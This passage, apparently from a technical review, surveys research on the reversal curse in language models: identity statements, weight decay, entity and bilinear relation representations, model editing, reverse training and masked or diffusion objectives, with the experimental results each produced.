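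The failure of the plain identity statements also helps to rule out a simpler explanation for the 50%, that the model only needed training to produce the wives' names. Earlier tests had shown that fine-tuned models tend to avoid names they haven't been trained to produce. But both kinds of identity data train the model to produce every wife's name, and only the rewritten statements led to correct reversals. This fits the conclusion of Coda-Forno and colleagues that reversal requires the model to learn to predict the answer, but shows that this condition isn't sufficient.

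Copying remained a problem even with the rewritten statements. Within a few training steps, the model answered "Bob" to the question about Bob's wife almost every time. The rate of this error fell to about 10% within the first 200 steps, then slowly rose again while the model was learning the reversals. Repeating the forward fact six times helped, and Ma and colleagues conclude that most of the training signal should come from the real facts, with identity statements as a supplement.

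Success also depended heavily on the length of the names. Accuracy reached nearly 100% when Ma and colleagues used single-token numbers, such as "34". It was about 50% for two-token names, such as "Sophia", and about 10% for three-token names, such as "Catalina". The theorems cover only single-token names, and Ma and colleagues do not explain why accuracy drops for longer ones. Full names, book titles and descriptions are usually longer than three tokens, so the method in its present form would probably help little with the facts about invented celebrities.

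Weight decay also had a strong effect. Accuracy was 12% with a weight decay of 0.15, 55% with 0.30 and 33% with 0.45. The theory gives reason to expect some sensitivity, because weight decay on two matrices pushes their product towards a small nuclear norm. It doesn't explain why too much weight decay lowers accuracy.

### Objective, data and parameterisation

These results show that generating text from left to right isn't enough to cause the reversal curse, although it is often given as the cause. The Llama model that named half of the wives still predicted each token from the ones before it, and it had never been trained on a husband's name followed by his wife's.

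Storage in one direction has three joint causes, at least in the models that the theorems cover. First, the objective trains the model to predict b from a, but not a from b. Second, the data contain nothing else that would train the weights for b as an input or tie them to a. Third, the way the model represents its weights determines whether it can learn the reverse link without examples of it. The reverse entry stays at zero after forward-only training with either one matrix or two, and adding identity statements makes it positive only with two.

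An objective that always strengthened both directions would also teach a model to reverse sentences that shouldn't be reversed. Zhu and colleagues point out that a model trained symmetrically on "John is tall" would also learn to produce "tall is John". The next-token objective doesn't distinguish reversible sentences from irreversible ones, so a model can learn the difference only from other text.

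The preference for a small nuclear norm doesn't supply that knowledge either. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on facts about where people lived and, for a few of those people, an unrelated second fact, such as the programming language they used. The models extended the second fact to other people from the same place, although nothing justified this. They did so somewhat less reliably than when the facts were really linked, as cities and languages are, but as few as four examples per group were enough. A reverse link that arises this way is therefore a by-product of shared features and doesn't show that the model understands what an inverse is.

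The theorems also assume one-hot entities, which may leave out something that matters in real text. Each one-hot pair has its own rows and columns, so the simplest solution for one pair is largely separate from the solutions for the others. Training on 140 other pairs in both orders therefore does little to help the model reverse a new one. Zhu and colleagues' 24-layer model, which used single-token entities, behaved this way.

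Kim and colleagues obtained a different result with overlapping names. They trained left-to-right transformers on the full family relations of 500 invented families, and on text about another 500 families that omitted who the mothers and fathers were. Members of each family shared a middle and last name. With weak weight decay, the models consistently failed to infer the missing parents from facts about sons and daughters. With strong weight decay, some training runs still failed, but others reached almost perfect accuracy. Models with the same architecture, objective and data can therefore differ in whether they show the reversal curse.

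## Representations of entities and relations that permit reversal

Kim and colleagues trained 27 models that differed only in weight decay and random seed, and only some of them could infer the parents missing from the text. The successful models must represent something that the others don't. One candidate is a single representation of each person, which the model uses both when reading the name and when producing it. Another is a representation of the relation that works in both directions.

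### One vector for each entity

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, began with an abstract setting without names, in which every entity and relation is a single symbol with its own learned vector. The model reads a subject and a relation and predicts the object. The data use six pairs of inverse relations, and each relation links an entity to exactly one other.

The model learns how the relations reverse from a group of 2,500 to 100,000 entities whose facts appear in both directions. A separate test group is three fifths as large. The training data give each of its facts in only one direction, chosen at random, and the model has to supply the other.

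Wang and Sun scored the models by mean reciprocal rank (MRR). For each test question, the model ranks all the candidates:

MRR = average of 1 / (rank of the right answer)

Ranks of 1, 2 and 4 on three questions would give (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3, or about 0.58. Ordinary GPT-2-style transformers with 1 to 18 layers scored between 0.810 and 0.975. A question where the right entity doesn't come first adds at most 0.5 to the total, so even at the lowest score, the right entity came first at least 62% of the time. Random ranking would score about 0.002 with the smallest set of entities. The reported scores are slightly inflated because each is the best test score of any checkpoint in a run of three million steps.

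This result is surprising because the 24-layer model that Zhu and colleagues trained on 200 pairs also had one token per entity but could not reverse anything. Wang and Sun used far more entities and trained for much longer. Their loss also compares the prediction with the entities' own vectors, so learning that Bob's wife is Alice should change the vector the model uses when "Alice" appears in its input. Ordinary next-token training lacks this update, though identity statements make up for its absence in Ma and colleagues' one-layer theory. No experiment has tested which of these differences matters.

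The test was also easier in one respect than inverse search on the bioS biographies, where the name always came first. The direction of each fact was random, so almost every test entity was the answer to some other training question.

Wang and Sun then gave each entity a two-token name, like a first and last name, with ten entities sharing each token. They trained ordinary transformers to predict the next token, with 50,000 entities in the learning group. Accuracy on the reverse facts was 0.0%, regardless of the model's depth or whether it used the same vectors for input and output tokens. Using the same token vectors for both doesn't give an entity a single vector, because each entity is now a combination of tokens.

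### Reading a person and predicting a person

Wang and Sun conjecture that the model represents a person differently depending on whether the name is in the input or is the answer. When "Alice Stone" is in the input, the lower layers combine the tokens into a hidden state at the end of the name. When Alice Stone is the answer, the upper layers build a state just before her name, and that state only has to produce the right tokens. Next-token training does not require the two states to resemble each other, so a fact learned with Alice as the answer may be of no use when a question begins with her name.

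They call this "inconsistency" and treat it as a case of the binding problem, the question in cognitive science of how a brain or network joins scattered information into one object. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* describes a similar mismatch between layers as one reason standard transformers fail to chain facts.

### How similar names interfere

The second part of the conjecture is about learning. In a model that reads names, the lower layers compute each person's vector, so training can change that vector only by changing weights that other people's vectors also depend on. Wang and Sun call the resulting interference entanglement.

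Take the last MLP layer before a person's vector is complete. Reading person a's name activates the layer's neurons with strengths α, and reading person b's name activates them with strengths β. Both vectors are weighted sums of the same columns vᵢ:

a = Σ αᵢvᵢ and b = Σ βᵢvᵢ

Let g_a and g_b be the directions in which the two vectors should move to lower the loss. After one training step of size η on text about both people, the vectors have moved by

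change in a = η(‖α‖² g_a + (α·β) g_b)

change in b = η(‖β‖² g_b + (α·β) g_a)

This leaves out the residual connection and assumes that α and β stay fixed during the step. Each person's vector moves partly in the direction meant for the other person, and the overlap α·β determines how far.

Suppose the two people are Anya Forger and Anya Fields, and the layer has three neurons, which respond to "Forger", "Anya" and "Fields". Then α = (1, 1, 0) and β = (0, 1, 1), so ‖α‖² and ‖β‖² are both 2 and α·β is 1. If Forger's vector should move in the direction (1, 0) and Fields's in the direction (0, 1), a step of size 0.1 produces these changes:

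| Training text | Change in Forger's vector | Change in Fields's vector |
|---|---|---|
| About both people | (0.2, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.2) |
| About Fields only | (0, 0.1) | (0, 0.2) |
| About both, if the names shared no neuron | (0.2, 0) | (0, 0.2) |

In the second row, learning a fact about Fields also changes the model's representation of Forger, who is unrelated to the fact. This happens because the two representations share structure based on how the names are spelled. Shared structure can be useful when it reflects something the people have in common, such as both being chemists.

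### Predicting the entity instead of its name

To test both conjectures, Wang and Sun built a model whose lower, "recognition" layers turn a name into a vector. Its upper, "semantic" layers take the subject and the relation and predict the vector that the recognition layers produce for the object's name. The loss is lower when the prediction is closer to that vector than to the vectors of other entities in the same batch. This is a version of the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which the AI researcher Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. The design keeps an entity's representations as subject and as object consistent, because the target for Alice as an answer is the vector that the model computes when it reads "Alice".

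With this change, the model could reverse facts about entities with two-token names. These are its MRR scores, averaged over three runs:

| Semantic layers for each recognition layer | 1 recognition layer | 2 recognition layers | 3 recognition layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.864 | 0.814 | 0.533 |
| 3 | 0.594 | 0.565 | 0.371 |
| 6 | 0.573 | 0.402 | 0.230 |

Deeper models did worse throughout. In the abstract setting, depth made almost no difference, with models of 1 and 18 layers scoring 0.947 and 0.944 on the same number of entities. Wang and Sun therefore attribute the decline to entanglement, which they expect to accumulate across layers. Scores also fell as more entities shared each name token, as the formula suggests, and some of the deeper models dropped to near zero when 20 entities shared each token.

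Widening the layers from 768 to 1,280 dimensions helped only a little. Replacing the last MLP layer of the recognition part with a memory layer helped much more. A memory layer is extremely wide, but only a few of its units respond to any one input, so each distinct name in effect gets its own vector again. The recognition part had about 61 million effective parameters with either the memory layer or two wide transformer layers, so the gain didn't come from extra capacity. An ordinary next-token predictor with a memory layer still failed to reverse facts. Separating the entities is evidently not enough if the model represents each of them differently as subject and as object.

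These experiments change the model and observe the result, which is better evidence about causes than a correlation. But Wang and Sun didn't measure how far apart the two states of a person are in an ordinary transformer. Besides changing consistency, their new objective may let a forward fact train the layers that process the object's name. The results show that shared and well-separated representations make reversal possible, but not that inconsistency prevents it in GPT-4.

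The design is also far from a usable language model. The researchers have to specify which part of the text is a name, and the model's answer is a vector that they match against a list of all the entities. The memory layer relies on each name belonging to a different entity, so it would tend to treat Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens as different people. Real names also overlap heavily. In the bioS data, each first name belongs to about 250 people. The bioS models still answered forward questions, so entanglement on this scale doesn't prevent a model from storing facts, although it could make reversal harder to learn.

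### Three forms for a relation

Kim and colleagues' account concerns the relation. Suppose s is the vector for the subject and o the vector for the object. Researchers have proposed three simple forms for what connects them:

- linear: o ≈ Ws + b
- translational: o ≈ s + v
- bilinear: score(s, o) = sᵀMo

The linear form multiplies the subject's vector by a matrix W and adds a fixed vector b to get the object's vector. The translational form only adds a fixed offset v to the subject's vector, as in older work on word vectors. The bilinear form uses a matrix M to give a high score to pairs for which the relation holds.

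The linear form describes many relations fairly well in one direction, but it often can't be inverted. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applied the linear map for each of 47 relations in GPT-J to the subjects of the other relations. Many maps worked for several relations because they extracted a broad property, such as country or gender, from the subject. A map that sends thousands of subjects to the same country loses the information needed to recover any one of them. The linear form also works badly for some relations whose answers are people. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, no linear method reproduced more than 6% of GPT-J's answers about company CEOs, although the model could name the CEOs of 69 companies.

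The bilinear form always has an inverse. A score is a single number, and transposing a number doesn't change it, so

sᵀMo = oᵀMᵀs

If M represents "husband", its transpose Mᵀ represents "wife". A small example with two couples shows how this works. Let the vectors be

- Alice = (1, 0) and her husband Bob = (0, 1)
- Carol = (0.6, 0.8) and her husband Dan = (−0.8, 0.6)

and let the matrix for "husband" and its transpose be

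M = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]] and Mᵀ = [[0, −1], [1, 0]]

To find Alice's husband, we multiply her vector by M, which gives (0, 1), and take the dot product with each candidate's vector. Bob scores 1 and Dan scores 0.6. Carol's vector times M is (−0.8, 0.6), so Dan scores 1 and Bob scores 0.6. To find the wives, we multiply by Mᵀ instead. Bob's vector becomes (1, 0), so Alice scores 1 and Carol scores 0.6. Dan's becomes (0.6, 0.8), so Carol scores 1 and Alice scores 0.6. The same matrix works for both couples in both directions. A fixed offset couldn't do this, because the offset is (−1, 1) from Alice to Bob but (−1.4, −0.2) from Carol to Dan.

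The equation holds for any matrix, so it doesn't by itself let a model reverse facts. The model has to learn from other couples that "wife" uses the transpose of "husband". It also has to store each new fact in the entity vectors rather than in the relation's matrix. If it learns that Eve's husband is Frank by moving their vectors until they fit M, then Mᵀ leads from Frank back to Eve. If it instead adjusts M to fit this one pair, the matrix for "wife" doesn't change. Zhu and colleagues' proof covers the second case. Their model was also bilinear, but its entity vectors were fixed, so training could store facts only in the matrix, and the model couldn't reverse them.

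Under both accounts, the model has to store the fact in a representation of the person that it uses in both roles, whatever form the relation takes.

### A thousand families

Kim and colleagues trained their models on 1,000 invented families, each with ten people across three generations. Thirty-six facts describe each family, using eight relations: husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother and sister. The 500 incomplete families are each missing 12 facts about fathers and mothers, and the models are tested on those facts. Each family has one document, which appears with its sentences in 1,000 random orders.

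In one of the incomplete families, the text lists Dalton as Jacob's son, and the model has to name Dalton's father. Jacob's wife Jamie also has Dalton as a son, so the model must work out which parent is the father, for example from the fact that Jacob is Jamie's husband. The model can combine several facts to reach the answer, but it must also reverse at least one of them, because no remaining sentence leads from a child to a parent.

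This test is easier in two ways than finding a celebrity from a description. First, the sentences about a family share a document and come in random order, so Dalton's name often comes before Jacob's in the training text, even though the sentence that links them starts with Jacob. Second, the question contains the family's middle and last name, and each family has only three fathers, so a model that recognises the family and guesses among them will be right a third of the time. Kim and colleagues class a model with an accuracy below 40% as having the reversal curse, but such a model may be guessing in this way.

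The experiment covered nine strengths of weight decay, from 0 to 6, with three runs at each. All 27 models learned the training facts perfectly, but only some of those trained with a weight decay of 1 or more learned to infer the missing parents. Strong weight decay penalizes storing every fact separately, which may push a model towards a structure that many facts can share, but it doesn't guarantee that the model learns one.

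### What the three probes found

Kim and colleagues fitted a probe for each of the three forms to the hidden states at people's names. They used 125 of the complete families to fit each probe and 125 others to test it. Guessing at random among the right kind of relative in the right family would again give an accuracy of one third.

In the models that could reverse facts, the bilinear probe's accuracy rose above 95% in the middle layers, from the sixth to the ninth of 12. The linear and translational probes averaged near or below one third. In the models that couldn't reverse facts, all three probes did badly on average, although a few of these models had a usable linear map for some relations. The models that couldn't reverse facts had learned all 36 facts about the test families just as well, so a model can store and recite family relations in both directions without any bilinear structure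 that this probe can detect.

The comparison between the three probes is uneven. The bilinear probe has about 800,000 parameters for each relation, while the offset has 896. The researchers didn't train the linear probe, but estimated it from the model's own computation on ten examples, and using 500 didn't help. The linear probe also predicts the state from which the model writes its answer, while the other two compare the states at two names in the same layer. Its failure therefore doesn't rule out a linear relation between the names. The comparison between the models is fairer because it uses the same bilinear probe, with the same number of parameters, which succeeds on one kind of model and fails on the other.

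The researchers then checked whether the fitted matrices behave as the algebra requires. In the successful models, the transpose of the "husband" matrix identified wives, and the transpose of the "sister" matrix identified brothers. Multiplying matrices also worked. A person's father is the husband of the person's mother, so in the notation used here

M_mother M_husband ≈ M_father

and the product did identify fathers. Accuracy was high in the same middle layers, and low everywhere in the failing models.

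The transpose test covered only husbands and wives, and brothers and sisters. The text gave both relations in both directions for every family, including the incomplete ones. Kim and colleagues didn't test the transposes from "son" and "daughter" back to "father" and "mother", which matter most for the missing facts. These relations aren't exact inverses, since the inverse of "son" includes mothers as well as fathers. The tests show that the successful models have the right kind of algebra, but not that they use it to find the missing parents.

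### Do edits reach the reverse fact?

If two directions of a fact share one representation, changing the fact in one direction should change it in the other. Kim and colleagues edited 50 facts per model, each time changing a woman's husband by fine-tuning the output weights of a single MLP layer. Almost every edit succeeded, both in models that could reverse facts and in models that could not. In the models that could, the edit also tended to make the woman the new husband's wife and her children his. These further changes almost never occurred in the other models. The models that could reverse facts also retained unrelated facts better after the edits.

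Edits to layers 1 to 4 spread best, although the bilinear structure was clearest in layers 6 to 9. Kim and colleagues suggest that an edit has to change a person's representation while the model is still building it.

Edits to ordinary pretrained models hardly ever change the reverse fact. In *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) edited models to say, for example, that Paris is the capital of England, and then asked them what the capital of England is. After editing with AlphaEdit, which changes a model's weights, Llama-3 8B gave the new fact 98.45% of the time in the edited direction and 0.88% in reverse. With fine-tuning, which is much like Kim and colleagues' method, the figures were 96.41% and 0.26%. The editing method therefore probably doesn't explain the difference between Llama-3 and the successful family models.

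This test is demanding because the model has to drop a well-known answer, London, as well as learn a new one. But most editing methods didn't make the correct reverse answer any more probable, so competition from London doesn't fully explain the failures. When the researchers put the new fact in the prompt along with worked examples, the model answered 51.78% of the reverse questions correctly.

Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, offer a more mechanical explanation of why edits don't spread. Their editor changes an MLP layer's output when the incoming state resembles a certain key. In LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, reworded forward questions activated an edit at about 0.61 of full strength, but reverse questions activated it at only 0.08. After they installed a separate edit for the reverse direction, the figure for reverse questions rose to 0.56.

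LLaDA-8B answered 22.4% of reverse questions as desired before any edit and 22.5% after a forward edit. The share rose to 42.0% with the separate reverse edit, and to 63.2% when the researchers based the edits on several partly hidden versions of each statement. So a model that predicts in both directions can still store the two directions of a fact under different keys. Coda-Forno and colleagues found signs of the same separation in models trained with masking.

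### Cause or correlate

Across Kim and colleagues' models, the accuracy of the best bilinear probe strongly predicted how well edits spread (R² = 0.939). This correlation doesn't establish that the bilinear structure makes reversal possible. If most models either reverse almost everything or do little better than guess, any property that separates the two groups will produce a high R². Strong weight decay could also produce both the bilinear structure and the ability to reverse facts, without either causing the other.

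A good bilinear fit doesn't identify the mechanism either. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), a bilinear probe judged relations between pairs of entities with 81.1% accuracy, even though the paper argues that the model works mainly by adding a fixed direction. To show that a model uses bilinear structure, researchers would have to change that structure inside the model and see whether the reverse answers change accordingly. Kim and colleagues suggest looking for attention heads that implement the matrices, since attention also compares pairs of vectors by multiplication, but they leave this to future work.

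Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, gave models facts in the prompt, such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol". They then replaced the hidden states at the first "Beth" with those at "Eve" from a prompt about another family, in which Eve's mother was Daisy. The models treated Eve as the daughter of Alice rather than Daisy, and as the mother of Carol, although the second half of the prompt still named Beth.

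From this and similar tests, Qin and colleagues conclude that the models represent the family's structure separately from the names and attach each name to a role in it. The models could then answer questions in either direction. A name and its role combine by addition, so a reversible representation of a fact in the prompt doesn't need to attach names to roles by multiplication. The pattern held in every model that could do the task, across several model families. Large language models can therefore build the kind of representation that both accounts require, at least when the fact is in the prompt.

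Researchers have found little sign of a bilinear structure with working inverses in what pretrained models have learned about words. Cao and colleagues used bilinear probes for word relations, swapping the two words in each pair to check whether the probe switched to the inverse relation. They counted a pair only if the probe was right in both orders, and subtracted the score of a probe trained on random vectors. The best result was 0.18, from Llama-3.1-8B, and part–whole relations reached only 0.07. The scores are low partly because the probes were often wrong in the original order. The main results also come from the last layer, while Kim and colleagues found their structure in the middle layers. Still, nobody has yet found the family models' structure in a large pretrained model.

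### Classes and comparisons

If Wang and Sun are right, the change of role that causes trouble in reversal should also contribute to the other failures. To say directly whether Anya was born in an even month, a model has to retrieve "October" as an answer and then use it as the starting point for another fact. This explanation fits the large benefit of hints in the bioS experiments, and it resembles the earlier hypothesis that a model retrieves facts in a form suited only to output.

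A comparison needs no such change of role if the model can learn to compare the two retrieved values as they are. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, very long training taught transformers to compare facts they had seen only as plain statements, but not to chain them. Inconsistency would predict this result, but it doesn't explain why the bioS model could hardly rank two majors.

Wang and Sun also trained a model on statements equivalent to "X equals 5", "Y equals 3" and "X plus Y equals Z", then tested whether it could work out that Z equals 8. Z appeared only as an object in training but was the subject of the question. With concept-level prediction, a memory layer and six semantic layers, the model reached an MRR of 0.718, while models that predicted the next token failed. The change that allowed reversal thus also let a model compute something from stored facts without writing anything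 down.

The bilinear account fits the classification and comparison results less well. Suppose that a matrix M gives a person s a score of 1 with their own major and 0 with every other. If L(m) is the luckiness of major m, then the luckiness of the person's major is

Σ L(m) sᵀMm = sᵀu, where u = M Σ L(m) m

The vector u is the same for everyone, so a model that has learned it can rank any two people's majors by comparing two dot products, and could classify majors in much the same way. If the bioS model stored majors like this, fine-tuning on 50,000 people should have been more than enough to find u, yet its rankings for held-out people were little better than guesses. Either the model stored majors in another form, or something other than the form limited its performance. Kim and colleagues' models could help decide between these explanations, since some have the bilinear structure and others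 don't, but the researchers tested them only on family relations.

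## What reversed data, masking and retrieval change

Researchers have proposed several remedies for the reversal curse, and each also tests how models store facts. A remedy might lead the model to store each fact once, in a form it can read in both directions, so that it could reverse any new fact it learned in one direction. Or the remedy might add a second entry for the reverse direction, which the model has to learn separately for every fact. The model can score 100% on a reversal test in both cases, so the score alone doesn't show which change the remedy made.

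### Training on reversed text

Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text twice, once as written and once backwards. The model still predicts one token after another, but in the backwards copy the end of the text comes first. The researchers compare this to learning a second language.

They tried several ways of reversing a text. Word-by-word reversal turns a sentence that ends in "to Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into one that begins "Pfeiffer Lee Mary to". In entity-preserving reversal, a separate program first finds the names and keeps their words in order, so the text begins "Mary Lee Pfeiffer to". Random segment reversal cuts the text into chunks of random length, up to a set maximum, and reverses the order of the chunks but not the words inside them.

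Names have to stay intact because the model must write them in the normal order when it answers a question. The researchers showed this with 10,000 pairs of made-up entities. The training text stated every pair in forward order and half of them in reverse, and the model had to complete the other reverse statements:

| Training | Two-word names | Three-word names | Five-word names |
|---|---|---|---|
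| Ordinary text only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| With word-by-word reversal | 95.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% |
| With chunks of up to three words | 100% | 100% | 79.2% |
| With names kept intact | 100% | 100% | 100% |

They also repeated the inverse search test on the bioS biographies, using five reworded and shuffled biographies per person and mixed training. Given all six attributes, a model trained with intact names produced the right full name 99.0% of the time, while word-by-word reversal left the score at 0.0%. When the question asked only for the last name, word-by-word reversal scored 99.3% and intact names 0.3%. A model trained on intact names has only ever produced "Forger" after "Anya Briar", so it can't give the last name on its own.

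Given only a birth date, every version of the model scored 0.0% at finding the full name. Shared birth dates can't explain this score. Each biography begins with the name, so in the backwards copy the name comes last, after all six attributes. Golovneva and colleagues conclude that the model ties the name to all the attributes jointly, much as the model trained on unvaried biographies tied the employer to everything before it.

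This result suggests that the backwards text created a separate entry, with the whole set of attributes as its cue. The models could still give birth dates from names. If they had been able to read that fact in both directions, they could also have given names from birth dates.

Fine-tuning experiments with invented celebrities support the same conclusion. When the original text put the name first, a model with 1.4 billion parameters scored 0.0% in the reverse direction after ordinary fine-tuning. Adding reversed text that kept names intact raised the score to 85.0%, and adding text reversed in chunks of up to 25 tokens raised it to 96.3%. But a model that had already seen about a trillion tokens of reversed text in pretraining still scored 0.0% when it learned the celebrities from ordinary text alone, so that pretraining hadn't taught it to reverse new facts. Most of the pretraining text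 was reversed word by word, which may have limited what the model could learn.

Keeping names intact while reversing the training text didn't help much when the original text put the description first, because the program that finds names doesn't keep descriptions intact. The model produced the right description from the name 5.7% of the time, compared with 70.7% when the text was reversed in chunks of up to 25 tokens.

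Training on text in both directions doubles the amount of text to process. To measure the tradeoff, the researchers pretrained models with 1.4 billion parameters on either two trillion tokens of ordinary text or one trillion tokens in both directions. When given the name of a celebrity's parent, a model trained mostly on word-by-word reversal, with some names kept intact, named the celebrity at least once in ten attempts for 10.4% of questions, compared with 3.9% for the ordinary model. On nine standard benchmarks, the model trained on text reversed in chunks averaged 48.8%. Ordinary training averaged 49.4% with the same amount of computation and 47.5% with the same trillion tokens, so reversal has little downside when text is scarcer than computing power.

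### The same facts in a different order

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, describe the problem in terms of probability. There are two ways to write the probability that a text contains a followed by b:

p(a, b) = p(a) · p(b | a) = p(b) · p(a | b)

The two products are equal for any valid probability distribution. But a language model computes each factor separately, and next-token training improves only the factors in the first product.

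Suppose the data consist of 100 equally common pairs (a, b). A perfect left-to-right model assigns probability 1/100 to each a and probability 1 to its partner b, so each pair gets 1/100. If the same model starts from b and guesses a at random, it assigns the correct a a probability of only 1/100. Even if its probability for b is correct, the pair then gets 1/10,000, which is 1/100 of the correct value, although the training loss is as low as it can be. A text of D tokens has D! possible orders, and the model may be accurate in only one of them. Kitouni and colleagues call this the factorisation curse.

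Their remedy is to train on all the orders. For two tokens, the loss is

−½[log p(a) + log p(b | a)] − ½[log p(b) + log p(a | b)]

For longer texts, hiding a random share of the tokens, from none to all, and having the model predict the hidden ones from the rest gives the same average. This method doesn't require reversing the text or finding the names in it.

On a small task with made-up keys and values, this any-order model answered every question in both directions. A model trained on next-token prediction scored 100% forward and 0% backward, and adding copies of the training data with the token order reversed didn't change either score.

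A model that swapped any two entities it had seen together could pass that test. The researchers therefore also used chains in which A points to B and B points to C, which require a model to distinguish the two directions. A model trained with entity-preserving reversal gave the wrong neighbour 44% of the time when the training text didn't mark the reversed copies. Adding simple markers removed these errors, and the any-order model never made them. So a remedy can teach a model the reverse direction without making it treat every relation as symmetric.

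The any-order model also identified 68% of people in a set of 10,000 bioS biographies from their birth dates alone, whereas reverse training had scored 0.0% on this task. The smaller population makes the test easier because fewer people share a birth date. But random hiding also gives the model a better cue, since it sometimes leaves the date visible while hiding the name and most of the other attributes. The model's backward accuracy was still rising long after its forward accuracy had reached 100%.

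For a more realistic test, Kitouni and colleagues built WikiReversal from Wikipedia passages and a database of the relations in them. In each case the passage mentions one entity before the other. For a passage about the financier Agostino Magliani, the forward question asks where Magliani was born, and the backward question asks who was born in Laurino. The models trained on all the passages and 80% of the questions, then answered the rest:

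| Model | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token, about 100 million parameters | 14% | 4.3% |
| Fixed share of tokens hidden, same size | 3.4% | 2.7% |
| Any-order, same size | 11% | 7.9% |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on next tokens | 21% | 5.2% |

The any-order model has the best backward score, but it is only 7.9%, and the model's forward score is below that of ordinary training. Mistral's backward accuracy was already about 5% at the start of fine-tuning, so it learned almost nothing from the passages in that direction.

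In a second version of the test, a model's training could include the forward question about a fact before the model was tested on the backward one. The any-order model's backward score then rose to 46%, while the small next-token model reached only 6.2%. The any-order model could evidently reverse a fact much more easily from a short question than from a passage in which many other words could serve as cues.

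### How filling in blanks helps

Kitouni and colleagues' method is a form of masked training, which diffusion language models also use. In each training step, the program hides some of the tokens in a text. The model predicts them from the remaining tokens on both sides of each gap. Only these predictions count towards the loss. Google trained BERT with about 15% of tokens hidden. For a diffusion language model, the program picks a new share of tokens to hide in each text, from 0 to 100%. The model can therefore write an answer by starting with only blanks and filling them in over several passes.

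The best evidence that this objective matters is a comparison that keeps the model and the data the same. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GLM, a model that supports both kinds of training, on text about invented celebrities whose names came before their descriptions. After next-token training, it never produced the name from the description. After training to fill in hidden stretches of text, the 2-billion-parameter version did so 88% of the time and the 10-billion-parameter version 74% of the time.

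They also adapted two Llama models by letting tokens attend in both directions during fine-tuning, which raised their scores from 0% to 68% and 72%. But when the description came first in training, the adapted models hardly improved at producing it from the name, although the right description did become more probable.

Masked training makes the model predict A from B as well as B from A, but Jeon and colleagues point out that this doesn't fully explain why it helps. From the sentence "A is B", masked training creates the training example "[blank] is B", where A belongs to the left of B. The reverse query is "B is [blank]", where A belongs to the right of B, and the model has never been trained to predict A in that position.

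They explain the transfer with a one-layer model. The score for A at the blank is a sum over the visible tokens:

score of A = Σ (attention to the token) × Y[A, token]

The table Y works like the matrix W in the four-token example, with rows for outputs and columns for inputs. In most current models, a token's position affects how much attention it receives but not its entry in the table. The exercise "[blank] is B" raises Y[A, B], and the query "B is [blank]" uses the same entry. If Y[A, B] is 6, and the blank's attention weight on B is 0.5 in the exercise and 0.3 in the query, B adds 3 to the score of A in the exercise and 1.8 in the query.

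Jeon and colleagues prove that when a training step on the exercise changes the column for B, that change also lowers the loss on the reverse query. How well the model retrieves the entry depends on attention. Under a simplifying assumption about how the model's vectors vary, they show that the attention scores in the two positions are positively correlated, at least for the distances they checked, which went up to 50 tokens.

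They tested the theory by changing how a one-layer model represents position. On ten-token sequences, all versions learned the trained order almost perfectly. Reverse accuracy was 11.5% when the model added a position vector to each token, which makes the token's contribution depend on its position. It was 43.1% with the rotary method that most current models use, and 99.8% with ALiBi, which only adjusts attention scores by distance. A next-token model of the same depth scored 0%.

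This is good evidence that a masked model can reuse what it learned in a new word order, but it doesn't show that the two directions share an entry. Y[A, B], which leads from B to A, and Y[B, A], which leads from A to B, are separate numbers. The model learns the first by predicting A and the second by predicting B. In masked training, it can learn both from the same sentence because sometimes one entity is hidden and sometimes the other.

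### Diffusion models that still fail

Larger diffusion models are much better than next-token models at reversal, but still unreliable. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned two of them, LLaDA and Dream, on facts stated in one order. On the T-REx set of facts, LLaDA scored 81.5% in reverse and Dream 35.0%, while three next-token models scored below 3%. On facts about real parents and children, LLaDA scored between 43% and 49%, depending on whether the parent or the child came first in training.

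He, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DiffER*, found even larger failures. They gave LLaDA further training on 1,513 statements of the form "A's parent is B", then fine-tuned it to answer "A's parent is whom?" with B. They did the same with companies and their chief executives. The table shows how it did on four wordings of the question:

| Question about parents | Score | Question about companies | Score |
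|---|---|---|---|
| Who is A's parent? | 92.0% | Who is A's CEO? | 83.7% |
| Whose child is A? | 24.5% | Whose company is A? | 77.8% |
| Whose parent is B? | 24.9% | What is B CEO of? | 0.4% |
| Who is B's child? | 46.7% | What is B's company? | 0.3% |

In the upper two rows, the question names A and the answer is B, as in training. The parent scores reflect both the direction of the question and its wording. LLaDA did worse on the forward question "Whose child is A?" than on the reverse question "Who is B's child?", apparently because the forward question's wording was less like the training questions. The company scores show the effect of direction more clearly. Rewording the forward question made little difference, but reversing it reduced accuracy to almost nothing.

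The fine-tuning may have contributed. It hid only the answer, never the question, so over 50 passes through the data the model was trained to produce B from A but never A from B. This can't be the whole explanation, because results on the parent questions were much better after the same fine-tuning. He and colleagues suspect that the data about companies are more one-sided to begin with.

They also found that 27% of the errors on parents and children involved broken names, such as "Charles Bhermerhorn" for Charles Schermerhorn. Their remedy hides whole names at once and adds 200 reversed facts and 200 exercises on inverse relations. It raised the reverse scores by only 1 to 3 percentage points. The test appears to cover the whole collection from which the 200 reversed facts came, so the model may have gained these points by learning those facts individually.

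### Why BERT failed on long attributes

The biography experiments seem to contradict the success of masked training. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models like BERT on the bioS biographies and found that the models couldn't even answer forward questions about held-out people, however varied the biographies were and whether or not training included questions from the start. The only exceptions were attributes made up of a single word or several independent words, such as the month, day and year of a birth date.

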